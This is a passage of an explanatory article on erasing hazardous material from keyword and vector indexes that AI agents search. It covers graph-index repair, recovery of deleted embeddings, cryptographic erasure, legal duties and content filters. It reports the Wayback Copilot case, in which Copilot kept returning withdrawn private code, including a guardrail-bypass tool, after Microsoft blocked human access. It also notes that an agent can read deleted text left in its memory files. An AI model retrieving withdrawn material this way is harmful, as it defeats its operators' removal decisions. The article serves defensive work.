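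Publishing the list would also be a mistake for hazardous material, because it would help people find pages with instructions for, say, a dangerous pathogen. Google sends copyright notices to Lumen, a Harvard research project that publishes them so that outsiders can check why results have disappeared. These checks are valuable because some notices are abusive. Donaldson mentions a physician who claimed copyright in his signature to hide a document about the suspension of his medical licence. For hazardous material, outsiders would have to make these checks in confidence.

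### Setting a deadline

Some storage engines limit how long deleted data can remain. Researchers at Boston University presented one such engine, Lethe, in 2020. It is for databases that arrange their files in levels, each several times larger than the one above. In these databases, a deletion adds a tombstone at the top, while the data it refers to may be at the bottom. The data are certain to be gone only after successive merges have carried the tombstone to the bottom. Ordinary engines start those merges when a level is full, so a database that receives few writes may take a very long time to finish a deletion.

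With Lethe, the operator chooses a deadline and the engine divides it among the levels, giving larger levels more time. For example, if each level is ten times the size of the one above, the engine could split a 111-day deadline into one day, ten days and 100 days for the three levels a tombstone has to leave. When a tombstone's time in a level runs out, the engine merges the file that contains it into the next level, whether or not the current one is full. In the researchers' tests, this increased the amount of data written by 4% to 25%. They published an extended version, Lethe+, in 2023.

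Lucene's standard merge policy has settings for the size and number of segments and the share of deleted documents, but none for how long ago a document was marked as deleted. An operator can enforce a deadline outside Lucene by recording when each hazardous document was marked and running a purge before the deadline, with the threshold for deletions set to zero. The operator should then check that no saved state of the index still holds the old files.

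How much work it takes to erase a marked document depends on the size of the store. At 100 megabytes a second, reading a 5-gigabyte segment and writing it back takes under two minutes, not counting processing. That is practical for an occasional dangerous document, but not for each of thousands of daily deletions. A store of 1,000 short notes is only a few megabytes, so its operator could rebuild the entire index every time. In either case, marking note 7 hides it from searches immediately, but there is no deadline for erasing it unless the operator sets one.

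## Why is deletion harder in the vector indexes that AI systems read?

Deletion is harder in a vector index because searches pass through some entries to reach others. Most large vector indexes are graphs. Each embedding is a node, and a search follows links from node to node towards the embeddings closest to the query. Removing a node can therefore stop a search from finding other embeddings, which doesn't happen when a document is removed from an inverted index.

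A small store can be searched without a graph, by comparing the query with every embedding. If an agent has 1,000 notes with embeddings of 768 numbers each, this takes 768,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a millisecond. The operator can delete note 7's embedding by removing one row from a table. With 100 million embeddings, comparing the query with all of them takes 100,000 times as much work, so engines examine only a small part of the collection and sometimes miss a close match. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs as the dominant way to do this partial search.

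### How a search moves through the graph

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but five notes on a line are enough to show the mechanism. Notes with similar meanings are close together, and note C is hazardous.

| Note | Position | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B |
| B | 2 | A, C |
| C | 5 | D |
| D | 8 | E |
| E | 9 | C, D |

Suppose a query has position 9 and every search starts at A. A links to B, which is 7 away from the query. B links to C, which is 4 away, and C links to D, which is 1 away. D links to E, which matches the query exactly.

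A real search keeps a list of candidates so that one bad turn doesn't ruin it:

1. It puts the starting note on the list.
2. It takes the closest candidate whose links it hasn't yet followed, and measures how far each linked note is from the query.
3. It adds those notes to the list and keeps only the closest *L*.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has followed the links of every note on the list, then returns the closest *k*.

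The number *L*, or *beam width*, controls how thorough the search is. A search with a larger *L* finds more of the right notes but takes longer. *Recall* is the share of the true *k* nearest notes that the search returns. A search that finds nine of the ten nearest has a recall of 0.9.

### What breaks when a note goes

If the operator deletes C and its row in the table, a search from A stops at B, so D and E disappear from the results although they are harmless and their data are intact. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, a 2024 paper, deals with these *unreachable points* in HNSW, a widely used graph index with several layers.

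A new link from B to D would restore the route. But C's row lists only D, and the index doesn't record which notes link to C, so the software has to read every row to find B and E. Storing each link in both directions would avoid this search, but Wu and colleagues point out that it would double the link data and make every insertion update two sets of lists. An inverted index has a similar gap, but a mark is enough to work around it because no other document depends on note 7 to be found.

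In *FreshDiskANN*, Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021) tested two simple ways of removing nodes from a graph. One deleted the node and all its links. The other also passed the deleted node's outgoing links to every node that had linked to it, then trimmed any list of links that had become too long. In each round, the researchers deleted 5% of a million image embeddings and put the same ones back. Although this left the collection unchanged, recall kept falling over 20 rounds in all three types of graph they tried. The graphs had become too sparse, and the researchers suspected that aggressive trimming was the cause.

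### FreshDiskANN's delayed repair

Their own method postpones the repair and trims fewer links:

1. When someone deletes a note, the software adds it to a delete list and leaves the graph alone.
2. Searches still walk through the note, but the software removes it from the results.
3. Once deletions reach about 1% to 10% of the index, the software finds every note that links to a deleted one and gives it the deleted note's outgoing links instead.
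4. It trims lists that have become too long.

In the example, B would receive a link to D, and E would lose its link to C.

The trimming rule makes the difference. Graph indexes usually drop a link if the source also links to another note that is closer to the target, since a search can take that detour. FreshDiskANN drops the link only if

α · *d*(detour, target) ≤ *d*(source, target)

where *d* is distance and α is greater than 1. For a link of length 12, the ordinary rule accepts any detour note within 12 of the target. With α = 1.2, the detour note must be within 10, so more links survive. Recall then stayed stable over 50 rounds of deleting and reinserting 5%, 10% or even 50% of the collection. It declined when the researchers set α to 1.

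The batch threshold delays erasure much as Lucene's merge rules do. In a graph of 1,000 notes, note 7 would remain until between 9 and 99 more notes were deleted. In an index of a billion, it would remain until millions more were deleted. The full FreshDiskANN system keeps most of its graph on a solid-state disk and repairs it during a background merge. Singh and colleagues describe this merge as starting when newly added items take up too much memory, so an archive that receives only deletions might never trigger it, as in old versions of Lucene.

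Smaller batches would shorten the wait, but Xie, Liu and colleagues found that existing systems scan the entire index even for a small batch. They also found that large batches degrade the graph.

A high average recall can also hide queries that fail badly. *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026) reports a test of FreshDiskANN on a standard sequence of insertions and deletions. The budget was just large enough for an average recall of 0.99 at the first search. Over the whole sequence, 18.5% of queries missed at least one of their ten nearest items, and the worst query found none of them. Deletion may not have caused all the misses, because the collection varied between 260,000 and about 5 million items, and a fixed budget becomes less adequate as a collection grows. Repairs after deletions took 45% of the update time.

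### MERIT's local repair and version numbers

Some newer methods repair the graph as each deletion arrives. Wu and colleagues published one of these, MERIT, in July 2026. It fixes the links it can find quickly and makes the rest invalid. Deleting C would work as follows:

1. MERIT marks C as invalid, which excludes it from searches immediately, and saves its list of links, here only D.
2. It searches for C's own embedding with a small budget, and keeps any note it finds that links to C. Starting from A, it finds B. It can't reach E, because the only route there went through C.
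3. It joins B and D with links in both directions, so D and E are reachable again.
4. It raises C's version number from 1 to 2 and removes C with its outgoing links.

E still has a link to C, but that link carries version number 1. When a search reads the link, the software ignores it because the versions don't match. The software removes the link the next time it rewrites E's list. If a new note later takes C's place in storage, the old link won't lead to it by mistake, at least until that place has been through 65,536 versions.

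When more than two notes need reconnecting, MERIT builds a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects them all. It then adds a few spare links, because a tree has only one path between any two notes and a search can easily miss it.

Wu and colleagues first measured how much harder deletion was than insertion in three earlier methods:

- *FreshVamana* is the part of FreshDiskANN that works in memory.
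- *IP-Vamana*, by Xu, Manohar and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Updates of a Graph Index for Streaming Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, searches for the notes that link to a deleted one.
- *Wolverine*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, looks for them within two links of it.

One test repeatedly replaced 1% of the items in Deep10M, a set of 10 million image embeddings. A separate test deleted half of three smaller collections and compared each method's speed with MERIT's. The last three columns show how many times faster MERIT was.

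| Earlier method | Deletion time relative to insertion, Deep10M | Sift1M (images) | Deep1M (images) | GloVe (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | 2.17 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.02 |
| IP-Vamana | 3.02 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| FreshVamana | 14.03 | 16.2 | 18.87 | 6.3 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as a speed-up of 3.02 to 18.87 times, but those figures are MERIT's best results against Wolverine and FreshVamana. Its smallest speed-up was about 1.4 times.

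For someone removing hazardous notes, speed is likely to matter less than damage to the remaining notes. Even FreshVamana took only about a millisecond per deletion on Deep10M, on a server running 128 threads, so 10,000 deletions would take about ten seconds.

On Sift1M, Wolverine's recall fell from 0.9962 to 0.9883 after half the embeddings were deleted, so the share of correct results it missed tripled, from 0.38% to 1.17%. On average, Wolverine found only 42% of the nodes that linked to a deleted node. IP-Vamana found 66%, and its recall rose slightly, to 0.9975.

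The damage was greater on Gist1M, a set of longer image embeddings. After Wolverine deleted half of them, about 8% of the rest were unreachable, up from 0.8%, and recall was 0.89. With MERIT, about 2% were unreachable and recall was 0.972. IP-Vamana did almost as well on both measures, so MERIT's main advantage over it is speed. IP-Vamana's disk-based counterpart also has to scan the full index periodically for leftover links, according to *Recast* (2026).

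### Does marking keep recall high or ruin it?

Two recent tests of marking seem to contradict each other. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports that marking kept recall higher than any other method, including periodic rebuilding. In *ANNLib*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that recall dropped significantly as they marked more items. Both tests removed items in stages without adding new ones and used HNSW or similar graphs.

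The main difference is whether a search may pass through a marked item. In the 2025 study it may, but it never stops at one. The paper also proves that this preserves the route. Suppose a search goes from B through C to D, always choosing the next item closest to the query, and C is then marked. Linking all of C's neighbours directly to one another would still lead the search from B to D, because D is closer to the query than C or any of C's other neighbours. Passing through C has the same effect without the extra links, which could number 496 for an item with 32 neighbours.

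ANNLib's code instead removes marked items from each list of links before the search can follow them. C's data are still there, but the search treats C as missing and can no longer reach D and E. This is close to the "no patching" method in the 2025 study, in which the software removes a node and repairs nothing. Recall fell fastest under that method, so the two sets of results agree when the methods are matched by what they do.

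The search budget also affects recall. In the 2025 study, after 80% of the items had been deleted, marking needed about three times as many distance computations as SPatch, the repair method the paper proposes. Marking's recall was about 5 to 10 percentage points higher, but some of that advantage may come from searching more. Wu and colleagues explain that if the budget is fixed instead, marked items take up places on the candidate list and leave less room for live ones, so recall can fall even when the search passes through marked items. Shen and colleagues kept their search settings fixed, but neither paper gives the beam width for its deletion test, so the effect of the budget can't be separated from that of the traversal rule.

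An operator choosing a vector database should therefore ask how its searches handle items marked as deleted. If searches skip these items, harmless notes may disappear from the results. If they pass through them, searches slow down or must be allowed to examine more items as marked ones accumulate. Either way, the embedding stays on disk until a later cleanup, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that an intruder could exploit it there.

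Shen and colleagues found that FreshDiskANN's batch repair restored recall to roughly the level of a newly built graph. Marking items as deleted and then repairing the graph took less time than rebuilding it, even when only 10% of the items remained.

### Removing a whole subject

Most of these tests delete items at random or in a fixed order, but someone removing hazardous material deletes notes on one subject, whose embeddings lie close together. This could cause more trouble for a search that keeps a fixed number of candidates. Suppose it keeps 50, and 45 of the 50 notes nearest to a harmless chemistry question are marked as deleted. If marked notes take up places on the list, the search can return only five live notes, even if the agent asked for ten.

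Clustered deletion also removes many neighbouring routes at once, but good repair seems able to handle it. *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates* (2026) tested a method called Yi on updates concentrated in particular regions and found that it preserved the graph's quality. However, these updates may not match the removal of every note on a subject.

Another solution is to divide the index into segments, as search engines do. *Building An Integrated Vector Database System in PostgreSQL* (Liu, Guo and Wang, 2026) applies Lucene's pattern of marks and merges to embeddings, with a separate graph in each segment. Under a mixture of insertions, deletions and searches, the system's recall stayed stable, while recall declined in pgvector, a popular extension that keeps its graph inside the database's ordinary storage. The system also handled about five times as many operations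 as pgvector, but a deleted embedding still stays in the index until a merge removes it.

Even a well-repaired graph can differ from one that never held the deleted note. While C was present, the software may have dropped a direct link between two other notes because they were already connected through C, and deleting C doesn't necessarily restore that link. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that such leftover structure measurably changes which passages a search retrieves, and that none of the remedies tested eliminated the effect. The index therefore fails the strict test of equivalence, but the leftover structure alone doesn't reveal the dangerous procedure.

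A full rebuild removes the leftover structure if the deleted notes are also gone from the source collection. Singh and colleagues put the time at 1.5 to 2 hours for 100 million embeddings on a 48-core machine. They considered that too long for a service that must reflect new documents continuously, but it is manageable for an operator who removes hazardous material a few times a year.

Before rebuilding, the operator should compare known hazardous material with every stored embedding, without using the graph. If E were also hazardous and deleting C had cut E off, an ordinary search would not find E, and the operator might conclude that no hazardous material remained. The rebuild would then make E searchable again.

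## What can still be recovered after a system reports a deletion?

A system usually reports a deletion once its searches no longer return the item. At that point, the item's text, index entries and embedding are normally still on disk, and there may be other copies that the delete command does not remove. The table shows what may remain of note 7 after an operator deletes it from an agent's memory store.

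| Place | What may remain | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment of a keyword index | Entries for the note's words, often its text | A merge or purge, then deletion of the old files |
| Vector index file | The note's embedding | A repair or rebuild that drops the entry |
| Database of texts beside the vectors | The full text, in space marked as free | Overwriting the free space |
| Logs and change histories | The text as someone saved or retrieved it | A separate deletion, or expiry of the log |
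| Replicas | A second copy of any of the above | The same steps on every machine |
| Backups | Everything the store held on that date | Expiry of the backup, or destruction of its key |
| Caches | Recent answers and retrieved passages | Clearing the cache |

Deleted text can remain in the database of texts, which is easy to overlook. SQLite, a small database that many programs use internally, marks a deleted row's space as free but leaves the bytes there until something overwrites them. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 harmless secrets, such as an invented door code, in long conversations and had a model write an agent's memories from them. They then deleted the 35 messages in the ordinary way, searched the files and found all 35 secrets word for word. They also read the code of mem0, a popular memory tool for agents, and found that its delete command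 copies the deleted text into a history table.

A person who gets hold of the disk or a backup, such as a thief or a dishonest employee, could find such leftovers. So could the agent itself, if it can open files on the computer that holds its memory. It might read the history table while looking for something else, which would put the deleted text in its prompt.

Theft and access by a running agent need different protection. Encrypting the whole disk protects the files if someone steals the machine while it is switched off, but a running agent can still read them. An operator can prevent this by running the agent under an account that can search the store but can't open its files, although that doesn't protect a stolen backup.

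### Recovering text from deleted embeddings

Someone who finds a leftover embedding can't read it directly, but they can try to reconstruct the original text with an *inversion model*, which is trained on many pairs of texts and their embeddings.

*Ghost Vectors* tested how much such a model could recover after a deletion. The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. ChromaDB no longer returned those articles, but its files had not shrunk. All 500 embeddings were still on disk, practically identical to the originals.

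The evidence for the other two systems is weaker. The researchers used an index from FAISS, a search library, that has no delete function, so its embeddings were certain to survive. They could not read the file format of Weaviate, another vector database, so they relied on its disk use, which grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This growth would be expected if Weaviate adds tombstones to mark deletions and cleans up later, but it doesn't show how long the embeddings last.

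The researchers also deleted 98 short biographies of living people and ran the inversion model on the embeddings. It recovered 46.4% of the places, 44.7% of affiliations such as nationality, 25.5% of the people's names and 6.2% of the organisations. Some of these details might have come from similar articles still in the store, so the researchers examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else. They recovered at least one correct detail from nine of these records.

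Results for medical records depended heavily on the kind of text. From 1,000 invented patient records, the model recovered 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but only 3.4% of drugs and no birth dates or record numbers. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive care notes, scoring below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared word sequences. After further training on medical texts and a more thorough search, the score rose to 0.232 on notes set aside for that comparison. Someone who copies a file today can therefore wait for a better inversion model.

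The Wikipedia articles scored 0.207, but part of that is chance. In another test, the researchers added so much random noise to the embeddings that they no longer resembled the originals. The model still scored about 0.073, because it produced fluent, generic text that shares some words with almost any article. About a third of the 0.207 may therefore come from this overlap rather than from the deleted embedding.

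*Ghost Vectors* also concludes, on thin evidence, that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. The researchers used three other embedding models only to compare finished reconstructions with the original texts. The inversion model scored just 0.020 on embeddings from an OpenAI model it had not been trained for. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveyed reconstruction attacks and found that every one needed either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. That requirement is a modest obstacle, because many stores use embedding models that anyone can download or rent.

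### Would partial recovery be enough for a technical procedure?

*Ghost Vectors* could recover names and places, but not numbers or drug names. A surname is useful to a thief even if the rest of the record is garbled, but someone following a laboratory procedure needs the right quantities and the steps in the right order. Numbers and drug names are closer to what a procedure depends on than names and places are.

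Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, measured how often an inversion model recovers a text exactly from its embedding, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, about one short sentence. With the most easily inverted of three embedding models, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets. The health-related texts were mostly ordinary questions, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. Code is probably the closest of the three to a technical procedure, since a small error can make either useless. Elaasar and Lopes did not separately measure how often numbers were recovered.

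An expert can work with an inexact sentence and fill in a missing step, so the chance of recovering a whole procedure exactly understates the danger. Suppose a procedure has ten one-line steps, each with its own embedding, and an attacker has an independent 24.5% chance of recovering each exactly. The chance of recovering all ten is 0.245¹⁰, or less than one in a million. Agents also tend to store longer passages. For passages of 16 to 128 *tokens* (words or parts of words), *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports a word-overlap score of around 50 out of 100. A reader would have many of the right words without knowing which ones were wrong.

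Elaasar and Lopes note that their inversion method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in the best setting of the original work on it. Embeddings can also contain details that an inversion model fails to extract. Ameur and colleagues compared each deleted embedding with the true sentence and 99 others that differed only in their numbers and invented words. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of the 35 secrets. To exploit this, a person would already have to know nearly the whole sentence, and the test doesn't show whether the match depended on the number or the invented word.

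With the methods tested so far, a leftover embedding is therefore unlikely to give a novice a complete procedure, though it could show an expert what the store contained and roughly how the procedure worked. Leftover text is much worse because anyone who finds it can read the whole procedure without an inversion model. Free database space, logs and histories are therefore a higher priority for operators than vectors.

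### Destroying the key instead of the data

*Cryptographic erasure* means encrypting an item and later destroying the key. If the operator encrypts note 7 with a key used only for that note from the day it arrives, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies in backups and free disk space. The operator doesn't have to find the copies or rewrite an index.

The version in *Ghost Vectors* encrypts embeddings when someone deletes them, then discards the key. Afterwards, the inversion model recovered 0% of the personal details. Deleting 500 embeddings this way took 2.5 milliseconds, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. The encrypted entries stay in the graph, and the paper reports recall of 90.4%, compared with 100% when entries are only marked as deleted. An operator would therefore still need to remove them eventually.

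Encrypting the embeddings at deletion works much like overwriting them with random numbers, so it can't protect an older backup that contains the originals. In the study's comparison of methods, a full rebuild did no better than marking because the researchers assumed that the attacker had copied the index before the rebuild. Their own method would also fail under that assumption, as they acknowledge. A rebuild does work against an attacker who gains access later, provided the operator has also destroyed the old files.

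Cryptographic erasure also depends on destroying every copy of the key. *Ghost Vectors* warns that SQLite leaves deleted keys in its free space, as it does deleted text, and recommends keeping keys in separate, protected hardware. Backups of the keys are just as dangerous. If last night's backup contains both note 7 and its key, anyone with that backup can still read the note after today's key is destroyed.

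A store with thousands of notes would need thousands of keys. Ameur and colleagues avoid storing them by computing every key from one secret number, using a tree. Here is how it would work with eight notes:

1. The software computes two numbers from the secret at the top, one for notes 1–4 and one for notes 5–8. It splits each of these in the same way until every note has its own key.
2. The calculation works only downwards. Someone with the number for notes 5–6 can compute those two keys but can't work back to the top.
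3. To forget note 7, the software replaces the top secret with three numbers, for notes 1–4, notes 5–6 and note 8.
4. The seven remaining keys can still be computed, but the key for note 7 cannot.

The real tree has 32 levels, so forgetting a note adds at most 32 numbers of 40 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes. The old secret must also disappear from the disk, but erasing a few bytes in protected storage is much easier than erasing a note from every copy of an index.

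When each item had its own key, Ameur and colleagues found none of the 35 secrets in the raw files. They could still recover information about 22 of them, because the model had written it into other notes that had their own keys.

### What a signed deletion record proves

*Ghost Vectors* produces a signed record of each deletion. The software combines the user's number, the numbers of the old and new keys, and the time into a fingerprint, then signs it with the operator's private signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and nobody has altered the record.

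The record is good evidence that the operator claimed to have deleted the data, which could matter in a dispute, but it doesn't prove that the data are gone. Its timestamp comes from the operator's own system, and nothing in it comes from inspecting the disk. An operator who had overlooked a backup, or whose software had left the encryption key in the disk's free space, could issue an equally valid record in good faith.

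### When an AI system reads the leftovers

In *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the security company Lasso showed that an AI assistant could return material its owners had withdrawn. The company asked Microsoft's Copilot about one of Lasso's own collections of code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The collection had briefly been public by mistake but was now private. Copilot returned its contents, apparently from a copy in the cache of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. ChatGPT, which also used Bing, sometimes acknowledged that the collection existed but did not supply its contents.

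Lasso then looked for other GitHub repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 and that their owners had since deleted or made private. It extracted 20,580 of them, belonging to 16,290 organisations, from Bing's cache and found more than 300 passwords, keys and similar secrets. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reports that Amazon, which Lasso had named among the affected companies, denied being affected.

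Lasso informed Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated the problem low severity and called the caching acceptable, but it removed the links to cached pages from Bing's results the following month and closed the site that served them. According to Lasso, people could then no longer open the cached pages, but Copilot still could. In January 2025, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a deleted collection containing a tool for bypassing the safety guardrails of Microsoft's AI services.

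That last example is close to the problem of hazardous knowledge. Someone had removed the source and Microsoft had blocked the way people reached the data, but the assistant could still reach it another way. Lasso doesn't report how many of the 20,580 collections it retested after the fix, so it's unclear how many the assistant could still reach. An operator who hides note 7 from a search page should also check that the agent's tools don't read from a different copy.

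### Legal duties to erase and to keep

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased on any of six grounds, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. There are five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. The organisation must erase the data "without undue delay" and normally has one month to respond to a request, though it can extend this by two months. The right covers only information about people, so it doesn't generally oblige anyone to erase instructions for making a pathogen.

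Regulators' experience with the right to erasure is still useful, because companies face the same technical problems when they delete personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, collected answers from 764 organisations for *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Half of the responding regulators were concerned about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for erasing data from them. The board accepts that altering a backup can be unwise, because backups are meant to survive an attack intact. In that case, the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. It should also verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. The board has not yet explained what "without undue delay" means for backups.

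An operator removing hazardous notes could follow the same advice by keeping a list of deletions outside the backup. Otherwise, restoring last month's copy would make note 7 searchable again.

Search engines often only have to hide a result, as in the court ruling on Google. This duty covers only searches for the person's name, so other searches may still find the page, as the EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) explains. The page's data also normally stay in the engine's index and cache, according to *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on the Right to Be Forgotten*, a summary of the 2019 guidelines by the law firm Hunton. *Ghost Vectors* cites those guidelines as requiring verifiable and irreversible erasure in every storage layer, but the EDPB wrote them for search engine cases, so they are weak support for such a rule in vector databases.

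A court can also forbid deletion. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, during a copyright case brought by news publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required the deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and much of the company's service for developers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

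OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set apart, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

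Destroying a key can't be undone, so an operator should check for a preservation order first. If there is one, the operator can move the hazardous material into separate encrypted storage that the agent can't reach.

### Checking a deletion

An operator can test a store with planted notes, much as Ameur and colleagues did:

1. Add harmless notes that each contain a random number and an invented word.
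2. Search every file, log, replica and backup for them.
3. Delete the notes with the normal command and wait until the deadline for erasing them has passed.
4. Repeat the search, and ask the agent about the notes while it has its usual tools.

Step 2 shows whether the search works. Many files are compressed, so a plain word search can miss text they contain. If the search can't find the notes before the deletion, failing to find them afterwards doesn't show that they are gone.

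The number of planted notes also matters. If a test finds no trace of 35 deleted notes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. With 300 notes, that limit falls to about 1%.

Another weakness of planted notes is that they are new, so they are probably in small, recent segments that the engine will soon rewrite, while note 7 may be in a large segment that it has not rewritten for years. The operator should therefore also search for a distinctive phrase from note 7 itself, and compare its embedding with everything left in the vector files.

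An agent may still disclose deleted information even when a search of the disk finds no trace of it, and *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for this separately. In *MemCut* (2026), researchers deleted the messages in which users had disclosed particular facts, along with the items derived from those messages, but 85% to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from indirect evidence elsewhere in the store. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), research on removing information deals almost entirely with unlearning in model weights, and hardly at all with deleting an item from an agent's memory along with everything derived from it.

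## How is hazardous material found before it is deleted?

An operator has to identify hazardous material before deleting it. Search engines mostly leave that work to the person requesting removal, because the request includes the item's address. A request to remove everything about making a certain pathogen doesn't specify any items, so the operator has to search the whole store and decide which ones it covers.

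### Addresses and topics

Google's *Right to be forgotten overview* asks people to list the web address of each result they want removed from searches for their name. Employees then review each request by hand. People submitted nearly 3.2 million addresses in a little over five years, according to Google. Orders to remove terrorist content also name an address. In the European Union, authorities fill in a form, *Annex I* (2021) to the regulation on such content, that asks for the material's exact location. The host must remove or block the material within one hour.

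In a case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2019) ruled that court orders can cover reworded versions of an illegal post, but only if the message is essentially unchanged and the host can recognise it without an independent assessment. According to Stanford CIS (2019), this seems to prevent courts from requiring that employees review and correct a filter's decisions. Removing a topic requires the kind of assessment that courts cannot order under this ruling.

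Someone also has to decide which material counts as hazardous. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 test prompts, separates catastrophic topics, a tiny part of biomedical knowledge, from a broader tier of dual-use research that legitimate scientists may need. An operator could delete notes on the catastrophic topics and restrict access to notes on the dual-use research.

### Ways to search a store

A keyword filter searches documents for listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology, and ended up with a list of 6,178. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. This takes very little computation, but it doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same term. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of "virus", which may be a term from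 medicine or computer security.

A *classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples that takes context into account when it scores each passage. The operator chooses the score above which a passage counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to check the documents that their keyword filter had caught. The two steps together removed 4.96% of one collection with a very low threshold of 0.0105, and 2.02% with a threshold of 0.5.

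*Near-duplicate detection* finds copies of a passage already identified. *TheBioCollection* (2026), a large collection of biological training text, compares fingerprints of normalised text, which typically ignore differences such as capitals and spacing. Other methods compare short runs of words, so they can also match copies with a few changed words. A 100-word passage contains 96 overlapping five-word runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 different runs, or about 90%, whereas a paraphrase may share almost none.

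Similarity search can find the paraphrase if the operator uses the known example as the query. It will also return safety rules and news reports on the same subject, so it is better at picking candidates than at judging them. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) describes how the organisers of an AI conference divided the work this way when looking for papers submitted twice. They used similarity scores to pick candidate pairs, had GPT-5 compare the papers, and had people review the results. They didn't give GPT-5 the similarity scores, so it couldn't base its judgement on them.

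A *provenance record* shows where each item came from and when the agent saved it. If note 7 is hazardous, the operator can use the record to list every other note from the same website, which gives them specific notes to locate instead of just a topic. They can also find summaries of note 7 if the agent logged what it was summarising. The record can't identify the first hazardous note, and it is only useful if the agent has kept it from the start.

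### How accurate are the filters?

A filter's *recall* is the share of hazardous items it catches, and its *precision* is the share of caught items that are hazardous. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues built had 98% recall and 58% precision on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. When they added web pages that the filter had already caught, every harmless page among them counted as a false alarm, and precision fell to 44%.

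Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested several detectors on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. A large model with written rules scored 0.96, and a smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94, but a model had written the test documents. On real training data, the smaller model worked well alone, but adding the large one as a second check produced an AI that was slightly better at hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. An operator should therefore test a filter on passages from the store it will search.

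*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports higher accuracy on a narrower task. Its filter caught 624 of 631 requests to design toxins and wrongly flagged three of 300 harmless requests. All seven missed requests involved proteins that scientists also study for purposes such as medicine or agriculture. Stored passages are longer and more varied than these requests, so the filter might do worse on them.

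*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints. A keyword filter kept 2,361, and GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the newest 1,000 of those. People did not check the results on a large scale, so precision and recall can't be calculated from these counts. The model also scored each paper three times on 17 criteria, and its scores often varied. No criterion reached an agreement of 0.8, the usual minimum for firm conclusions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.33 for the synthesis routes criterion, which is among the most relevant to a dangerous procedure.

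Identifying documents about a particular topic is hard even when the topic isn't sensitive. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested three current AI tools on sorting 102 articles by whether they discussed a weather pattern called the Spanish plume in any depth. The tools found all 18 that did, but only 21% to 35% of the articles they selected were relevant.

### What small error rates do in a large store

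Suppose a filter catches each copy of a procedure 95% of the time, and the store holds ten independently worded copies. The filter will catch all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40% of cases, at least one copy survives, which is enough for an agent to find the procedure. To bring that risk below 5%, the filter would have to catch each copy about 99.5% of the time.

This assumes that the filter's errors are independent. If the ten copies are identical, the filter either catches them all or misses them all, and the chance that it misses them is only 5%. On average, half a copy survives in either case. Real paraphrases probably fall between the two.

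When hazardous material is rare, most of the passages a filter flags can be false alarms. Suppose 200 of a million passages are hazardous, and the filter flags 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,998 passages. Even if it also catches all 200 hazardous passages, they make up less than 2% of the 10,198 it flags.

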